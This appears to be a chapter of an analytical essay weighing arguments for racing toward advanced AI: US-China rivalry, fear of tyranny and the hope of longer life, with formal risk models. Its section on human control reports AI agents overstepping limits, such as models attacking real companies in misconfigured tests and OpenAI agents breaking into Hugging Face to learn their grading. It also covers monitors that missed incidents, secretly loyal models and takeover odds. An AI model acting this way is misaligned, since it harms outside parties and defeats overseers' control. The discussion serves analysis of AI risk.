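Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and tiny drones could find and disable its missiles and submarines.

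He also wanted the lead for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure its AI was under control, but one only two months ahead wouldn't dare. He dismissed a treaty as unstable, since a country that secretly broke it could win everything within months. He thought the time to offer China a deal was when the United States was clearly going to win. He wrote of what China could do "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", so even he didn't think its government was racing yet.

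In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach looked back at these predictions and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to guard AI like a military secret, but the government loosened some controls on chip exports.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. It described a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The administration wanted fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, more exports of American AI to allies, and more research on how to control AI systems. This is a contest for markets as much as for superintelligence, and losing market share would be less serious than losing a war.

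Dario Amodei of Anthropic is much more worried about AI than the White House is, but he accepted most of the same premises in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagined powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat among those who might use such AI to seize power, because the party combines strong AI with autocratic rule and a high-tech surveillance state. He wasn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter a country with such AI. He also feared that whoever led in AI could use each generation to build the next and pull further ahead.

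Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. But he thought democracies could slow down slightly if they denied China advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would give them a few years' lead, and they could use part of it to build AI more carefully. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and admit other countries that met its standards.

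The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called this accelerationism and argued in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Another weakness in Amodei's case is that he criticises people who predict disaster from first principles, but his claim that nobody could persuade autocracies to stop is the same kind of prediction. His position had changed by the autumn, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined his call for a slowdown, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

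### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

The United States and China now talk about AI safety while continuing to compete. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

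In an interview broadcast on November 8, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. The interviewer, Ross Douthat, reminded him that some industry leaders see a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump replied that China would have AI, and that the risk was less real than people claimed and could be managed. These are separate answers, because he needs the argument about China only if the risk is large, like the 10% Douthat cited.

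Trump also wrongly said that China had no guardrails. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, told Global Times (环球时报) in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026) that China also has specific rules for humanlike AI and AI agents. She rejected the view that the competition is zero-sum.

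These rules don't guarantee that Chinese AI is safe. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants the US government to restrict their access to chips, but the gap is too large for commercial bias to explain.

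China's leaders publicly favour cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation three days after the White House published its plan in 2025. Xi Jinping called for the two countries to keep AI under human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These statements are weak evidence of what China would do with a lead, since a country that is behind has more to gain from calling for cooperation. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports.

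After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance with the agreement.

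The incident channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it wasn't an attack. But an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

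### How much Americans care about leading

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, in a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too or not at all important. The share who thought it extremely or very important was 56% among people aged 65 and over, compared with 26% among those under 30, and 54% among Republicans, compared with 34% among Democrats.

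Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. Both Trump and Anthropic say the opposite.

People who want their country to lead in AI don't necessarily want to drop safety rules to do it. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports an earlier Gallup survey in which 79% said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred maximum speed with fewer rules. At least 59% must therefore have both thought the lead important and wanted to keep the rules.

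### How a race makes AI more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

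Three numbers describe the race:

- n is the number of teams.
- μ is the highest capability a team can have, with every level from 0 to μ equally likely. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0 and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

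Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1 ÷ n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e ÷ μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε ÷ n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ ÷ (e × n).

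Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | Holds while | Chance of disaster at higher μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en) | μ < en | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 1 − nμ/((n+1)(en−e+1)) | μ < en−e+1 | (en−e+1)^n/((n+1)μ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) | μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) + (μ−e)^(n+1)/(e(n+1)μ^n) |

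If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 know nothing, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. Weak teams cut safety because they would probably lose otherwise, and strong teams cut it because they expect weak teams to do so. The winner's capability is two thirds on average, so its average safety is one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

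If the teams' capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. A team that is 0.3 ahead can adopt a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could overtake it only by dropping to zero safety, which would guarantee a disaster. The average gap is one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

Fiona values success at 100 if America achieves it first and at 60 if China does, so her enmity is 0.4. If both teams had that level of enmity, the 0.3 lead would allow a safety level of 0.75 instead of 0.3, because the team behind would have less reason to take risks.

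| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.4, μ = 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability strongly affects who wins, because a less capable team that takes large risks rarely beats many rivals.

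The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure μ, and real teams can copy each other or make agreements. But the model supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because a leader with a bigger lead chooses more safety. It also shows that making losing less frightening can achieve the same safety. Speeches about a fight for the free world's survival make losing more frightening.

### Whether China is racing for AGI

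Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, called the race to superintelligence "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. He found little evidence that China's government was trying to build superintelligence to dominate the world. Its plans were mostly about using AI throughout the economy. He warned that Americans who believed in the race could start one and give up on cooperation that was still possible.

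China's main AI policy fits his description. In August 2025, its government published the "AI+" plan, which aimed for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. According to Bessent, Chinese companies are also ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can legally buy. A government in a desperate sprint would probably want every chip it could get, though it might also refuse them to help its own chipmakers grow.

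However, some Chinese companies openly aim for AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is its goal, and the head of Alibaba spoke of superintelligence in September 2025. China's leaders could also change their minds quickly, especially now that American AI has begun settling famous mathematical problems.

People have misjudged a rival in this way before. Refugee physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else kept working on it.

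### How long a lead lasts

American companies may not be able to turn speed into a lasting lead, because others copy them. OpenAI released its first "thinking" model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 as a free download, and it did about as well as OpenAI's best thinking model on maths and coding tests. Chinese labs also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead. Once a model is free to download, users can remove its safeguards.

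When American companies move faster, they help their rivals move faster. If a Chinese lab needs six months to copy each advance, doubling the pace in America brings both countries to AGI sooner, and China still arrives six months later. Everyone then has less time for safety work.

Anthropic concludes that the US government should stop the copying and close gaps in its chip controls, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites an analysis predicting that China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If Anthropic is right, the size of the lead depends more on chips and security than on how fast American labs work. Fiona could support both export controls and a slower pace at home, which is roughly what Amodei proposed in January.

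A short lead might still be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. But in the closest historical example, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it neither subdued the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building its own with help from spies. Aschenbrenner could reply that America had few bombs then and that superintelligence could disarm a rival without a war, though the second claim is untested.

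### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described a standoff they called mutual assured AI malfunction. They argued that if one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Each country would know this and hold back. Because of this threat of sabotage, they warned the United States against a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb.

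If they are right, even the fastest country can't reach safe dominance by sprinting, and Fiona's premise about speed fails. But their plan requires each side to notice in time that the other is getting close. METR's November report showed how hard that is, since the clearest signs of faster progress at Anthropic were in unreleased models. An unsure government might attack too late or in response to a false alarm. Data centres can also be spread out or buried. The threat of sabotage gives countries a good reason not to count on winning a race, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement.

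### How much risk rivalry can justify

If Fiona scores a world without AGI at 90, her risk ceiling is 1 − 90 ÷ 100, or 10%. But she doesn't think that world is on offer. If the alternative is China building AGI with catastrophe probability q, and America would win by going ahead, she should go ahead if

(1 − p) × 100 > (1 − q) × 60.

If q is 30%, restraint is worth 42 to her, so her ceiling rises to 58%. If the two countries' AI would be equally dangerous, p equals q, and she should go ahead at any risk short of certain catastrophe because holding back wouldn't make anyone safer. The race argument can therefore justify more risk than any of the previous reasons.

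The calculation changes if both countries can hold back. Suppose building AGI in a hurry carries a 30% risk, whoever does it, and building it carefully under an agreement carries 10%. When both countries do the same thing, each is equally likely to get there first, so success is worth 80 to Fiona on average. Leaving out any cost of delay, the four outcomes are worth this much to her:

| | China holds back | China races |
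|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 72 | 42 |
| **America races** | 70 | 56 |

She wants America to race if China races, because 56 is better than 42, and to hold back if China holds back. If the two countries could trust each other, both would hold back and get 72. The highest risk at which she thinks racing is justified would then fall from nearly 100% to 10%, even though she likes the Chinese government no better than before.

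With these numbers, she should favour holding back only if she is more than 87.5% sure that China will do the same. If inspections let America catch China cheating early and rejoin the race, being cheated would be worth 54 instead of 42, and she would need to be only 50% sure. Buterin's proposal for chips that run everywhere or nowhere is also meant to reduce the trust required.

Aschenbrenner thought the temptation to cheat would ruin any such deal. In this example, Fiona is tempted to race while China holds back only if she thinks the risk of doing so is below 28%. Above that, she prefers the agreement even if she is certain to win. A treaty is therefore more stable when both governments take the danger seriously, and Trump's view that people exaggerate the danger makes a treaty harder to keep.

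If Trump is right that America leads in AI by at least a year, its companies could spend six months on safety work without a treaty and still be ahead. But Anthropic estimated in May that the lead was only several months, in which case the same delay could use up all of it.

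## Misuse by people or loss of control: who would hold the power

Gina expects powerful AI and assumes that people will control it, but she worries about who those people will be. She thinks a company boss, a president or an international agency could use AI, or the power to forbid it, to rule over everyone else. She wants AI to advance and spread quickly, before any of them can take control of it.

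Several positions on Mowshowitz's list start from this worry but lead to different policies. A person who distrusts one company wants its competitors to hurry. Someone who fears a world government opposes a global ban but could accept national safety rules. Someone who thinks all regulation ends up serving the powerful opposes both. Gina holds all three views.

### Getting there before the wrong people do

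Fiona worried about a rival country, but people in the AI industry have long had the same worry about rival companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. That December they and others founded OpenAI. In 2017 two of their co-founders told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that the same fear was a reason not to give Musk control of OpenAI.

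Dario Amodei makes the most developed version of this argument today. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Amodei described a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier. As an example, he said Anthropic had its most powerful class of models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June. In the meantime, it offered them to selected partners, who used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own security. He thinks Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by doing this.

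That is a real benefit that a company with weaker models couldn't have provided. But anyone who distrusts the leaders can use the same argument to start another company. OpenAI was founded to counter Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each decision may have been sensible by itself, but together they turned one feared project into four competing ones. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely.

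Competition can also change a company that people expected to be trustworthy. Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### The fear that a worldwide stop would be a tyranny

Peter Thiel is the best-known advocate of this argument. In his 2025 interview with Douthat, he said people's default answer to existential risks is world government, and that a tyrant could take over the world by talking about such risks nonstop. He would rather have many countries and companies free to experiment than one authority able to stop them all.

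The argument is strongest on enforcement. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 advanced chips today, so an agency only has to watch very large data centres. At that rate, it would take about 400 of the same chips after five years and fewer than two after ten, by which time the agency would have to inspect offices and homes.

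The agency could slow this trend by banning the research behind it. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computers it needs, and research into better algorithms. But then the agency would be policing ideas, and Gina is right to find that alarming.

Her argument is much weaker against a short pause. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Governments have also given international inspectors real powers without creating a world government or a tyranny. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, inspectors can visit chemical plants, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria cheated, so the system isn't perfect.

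A tyranny that had given up advanced AI would also find it hard to last, because it would need human officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. The danger is much greater if the authority bans AI for everyone else and keeps it for itself, so it matters that Buterin's proposed chip controls would allow no exemptions.

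### Licensing, large firms and open models

Marc Andreessen argues that even modest rules would give a few large companies control of AI. He borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely fear it, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups.

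A licence that costs $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Something similar happened when Europe's privacy rules took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon afterwards websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became more concentrated.

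Suspicion of the big AI companies grew in May 2023, when Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. He said the rules shouldn't burden small companies, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later accused him, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the industry's regulators. Meta had its own interest in the matter because it gave its models away.

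Events since then don't fit the charge well. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that mainly covered models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. If the large firms had wanted rules to keep out small rivals, they would have had little reason to fight this bill, though it would have kept out few rivals anyway.

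Large companies can also capture regulation by making it weak. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress leaked in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it was stronger in some ways than the bill it was based on, but it would have overridden so much state law that passing it might have been no better than passing nothing. Calvin said the draft also seemed to set a very high bar for the government to block a dangerous model. Gina should worry about this kind of capture too, but having no law would suit the companies even better, so the remedy is a stronger law.

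Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, has made the most careful case for open models. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment" (2023), he argued that if AI becomes enormously powerful, restricting it to a few licensed companies would give them enormous power over everyone else. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave people free to develop models.

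### Whether people would stay in charge

Gina's arguments all depend on people controlling AI. Usually they do, but the exceptions in 2026 were serious.

In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems. In each case, testers gave a model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access. They had misconfigured the test, so the model did have access, and it attacked real organisations.

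One model recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. Another stopped once it realised the systems were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, it usually continued. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. It still attacked when researchers edited the record to make that evidence clearer, and stopped only when they made it unmistakable.

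These models weren't trying to take power from anyone. Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue with the task. It found no sign that they had hidden their actions, worked together or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It also searched about 481 million records and found no other case as bad.

But people can stay in charge only if they notice what an AI is doing in time to stop it. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its tests before release had not shown that its models could behave this badly. Anthropic later tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as one where nothing real was at stake.

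In a larger incident, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* reports that many security specialists blame carelessness. It agrees that known precautions would have prevented the break-in, but says that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. It expresses cautious optimism that control methods can keep up if companies invest enough in them, and argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

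Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is far more worried. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in developed in almost the same way as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, which are large, were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. Christiano thinks that if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, the chance of a takeover would be something like 50%. He says any such number is subjective, and he hopes the real risk is much lower because he doesn't expect companies to go quite that fast. Gina wants them to go as fast as possible, so she can't use that reason to expect a lower risk.

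In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on that internal report, which Anthropic wrote about itself.

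This judgement may be correct now, but it holds only while models' abilities are limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its analysis. A blog post about that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

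The speed-up that METR reported in November shortens the time that judgement can be relied on, though Mowshowitz notes that METR's estimate ranged widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

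This doesn't prove that stronger models will try to take over, and newer ones may even behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. But if a later model could do ten times as much damage when it misbehaved, its expected harm would still be almost four times that of Mythos 5. The later models' outputs also correctly identified the scenario as a simulation, so their behaviour there is weak evidence of what they would do outside one.

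Outsiders also see less than they need to. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Gina counts on competition to keep companies in check, but in this case it gave Anthropic a reason to withhold evidence.

### How fast progress could help someone seize power

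If Gina is right and AI always does what its owner wants, that obedience could let a tiny group take over a country, even an established democracy, according to Davidson and colleagues. Today a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, but he would no longer need them once AI can do their jobs.

They describe several ways this could happen. A president might insist that military robots put his orders above the law. The head of an AI company might order its AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models would make their successors loyal to him too, until the army bought weapons that ran on them. Or a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan a more traditional coup.

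All of this requires AI much more capable than the models of April 2025, when the paper came out. The secret loyalties are the most speculative part, because nobody knows whether auditors with good tools would find them. But the paper's central point, that rulers have always needed other people, doesn't depend on that.

Fast progress makes a coup easier because it can turn a small lead into a huge one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone brings as much progress as the previous three years. Three years is about the time between the releases of GPT-2, which often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and ChatGPT. In that case, a company four months ahead of its rivals could have an equally large advantage over everyone, including the government officials meant to inspect it. It could use national security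 as an excuse to lobby for restrictions on its rivals, which is the kind of regulatory capture Andreessen warns about.

Other forces work against the concentration of power. More than twenty groups have trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, and rivals can copy or steal a leader's work. Davidson and colleagues think these forces are weaker than the ones that favour the leader. Chinese companies have since had success in catching up, which suggests that this view may have been too pessimistic, at least while humans still direct the research.

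They want companies to submit their models to independent audits, governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. They don't call for a general slowdown, but these protections have to be in place before AI becomes good enough to help with a coup, and faster progress leaves less time to build them.

Some of their advice should please Gina. They oppose merging frontier AI development into a single government project unless other dangers make it necessary, because nobody outside the project would know enough to check its work. So people who want to slow AI down by centralizing it could make a coup more likely, even though a single project would have no domestic rivals to race and might be easier to secure against theft.

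Human and AI seizures of power also can't be neatly separated. If a general staged a coup using AI that only appeared loyal, the AI could later take power from the general.

### How widely to share powerful AI

Open models are a partial check on such a group. Once anyone can download a model, its developer no longer has exclusive use of it, and outside researchers can study it. But open models have usually been months behind the best closed ones, and Davidson estimates that a few months could one day mean years of progress. Unequal computing power also limits this check, because even if both have the weights, a company might be able to run a million copies of a model and a citizens' group only ten.

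Sharing models widely also gives dangerous capabilities to people who couldn't have built a model themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and misuse of biology. Anthropic could stop these people because its models run on computers it controls. Nobody can cut off a criminal who has downloaded a model's weights. But safeguards on closed models can fail too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in the filters meant to catch chemical and biological misuse.

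The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why expertise matters. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Two years earlier they had sprayed anthrax over part of the city, but the strain was harmless and nobody fell ill. An AI with expert knowledge might have corrected their mistake.

Giving more people or groups a very dangerous AI ability can make a seizure of power less likely but a mass killing more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lone holder of the ability has a 20% chance of using it to seize power. With more holders, who can resist each other, that chance is divided by their number. Each holder also has a 0.05% chance of causing a mass killing, either deliberately or by letting the wrong person use the AI.

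| Number of holders | Chance of a seizure of power | Chance of a mass killing | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.05% | 20% |
| 20 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 39% | 39% |

In this example, twenty holders are much safer than one or a thousand. The best number would be higher if sharing helped defenders more than attackers, as it may for software security, where anyone who finds a weakness can fix it. It would be lower for the ability to design viruses, since a new virus can spread faster than a vaccine.

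Davidson and colleagues therefore treat each ability differently. They would share AI that is good at planning and strategy widely, preferably with the public, and give AI that is good at hacking first to the people who protect important systems. They would restrict access to AI that is good at designing weapons and have several branches of government oversee it. A blanket policy of either open models or secrecy ignores these differences.

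Whether speed helps also depends on where the danger comes from and how widely people share the power.

| | Power concentrated | Power dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger from people** | A ruler or company boss could seize control. Slow the leader down and help others catch up. | Small groups could carry out terrible attacks. Build defences and harmless tools quickly, but hold back dangerous abilities. |
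| **Danger from AI** | One project could lose control. Slow it down, which is relatively easy because it has no close rival. | Many projects race, and any of them could lose control. Slow all of them down by agreement, because one stopping alone changes little. |

Gina's fear of a tyrant belongs in the top left cell, where there is a good argument for speeding up only the projects that are behind. If every project speeds up, the leader does too, and it may reach the point where its lead starts to grow by itself.

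### How much risk the fear of tyranny can justify

Gina thinks that a tyranny nobody could ever overthrow would be as bad as extinction, so she scores both at zero. Let a be the chance of such a tyranny if AI goes ahead without a catastrophe, and b the chance if some authority stops it. She should favour going ahead if

(1 − p) × (1 − a) × S > (1 − b) × N.

Her risk ceiling is therefore

1 − (1 − b) × N ÷ ((1 − a) × S).

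If she scores success at 100 and a free world without AGI at 90, the ceiling depends on the two chances of tyranny as follows.

| Chance of lasting tyranny with AI | Chance of lasting tyranny if an authority stops AI | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% | 0% |

Hating tyranny raises her ceiling only if she also thinks that stopping AI is more likely to cause tyranny than building it is. She would need something like the second row to accept Christiano's coin flip. If Davidson and colleagues are right about coups, the last row may be closer to the truth, and then fear of tyranny is a reason to stop AI even if AI would never escape human control.

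A temporary slowdown is even harder for her to reject. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and, if AI avoids that, a 20% chance of lasting tyranny. Ten years of work on alignment and on safeguards against coups would cut both risks to 10%. If she scores success now at 100 and success ten years later at 98, going ahead now is worth 64 to her and waiting is worth 79.4, assuming that enforcing the delay carries no risk of its own. She should oppose the delay only if she sees more than a 19% chance that the people enforcing it would set up a lasting tyranny. Without advanced AI, they would need many soldiers willing to obey them.

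## The hope of living much longer

Ben is sixty-eight, and an American man of that age can expect to live about fifteen more years. He wants AI companies to hurry because he thinks only AGI is likely to lead to a cure for ageing in his lifetime. If they take twenty years to build it instead of ten, he will probably die first.

The same argument applies to everyone. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year. If superintelligence could end ageing and disease, each day of delay would seem to cause thousands of deaths. Marc Andreessen had deaths like these in mind when he called slowing AI down a form of murder. But the daily figure only measures the deaths caused by delay if the AI works, the cures arrive at once and everybody gets them.

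Readers of Bostrom's online version argued about whether a slowdown would harm the people who died waiting for AI medicine. One compared a government that blocks such medicine to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Another replied that nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have found a cure, though people do sue the factory that gave them cancer. This distinction can't help Ben much, because a company that releases an AI that kills people has harmed them by either reader's definition of harm.

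Ben's argument is strongest on the person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who exist now. Those people will all die anyway if nobody cures ageing, so a catastrophe would deprive them of the decades they have left. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes the lives of everyone who might have lived later, which could make it vastly larger. Bostrom uses the person-affecting view throughout the paper, although he says he would not endorse it all things considered.

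### How the risk ceiling reaches 97%

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, until an accident or something similar killed them. If launching has a probability p of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

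(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40.

The risk ceiling is therefore 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the ceiling would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33%.

His general formula also allows for life getting better as well as longer:

risk ceiling = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If a year after the launch is twice as good as a year before it, the ceiling rises from 97.1% to 98.6%.

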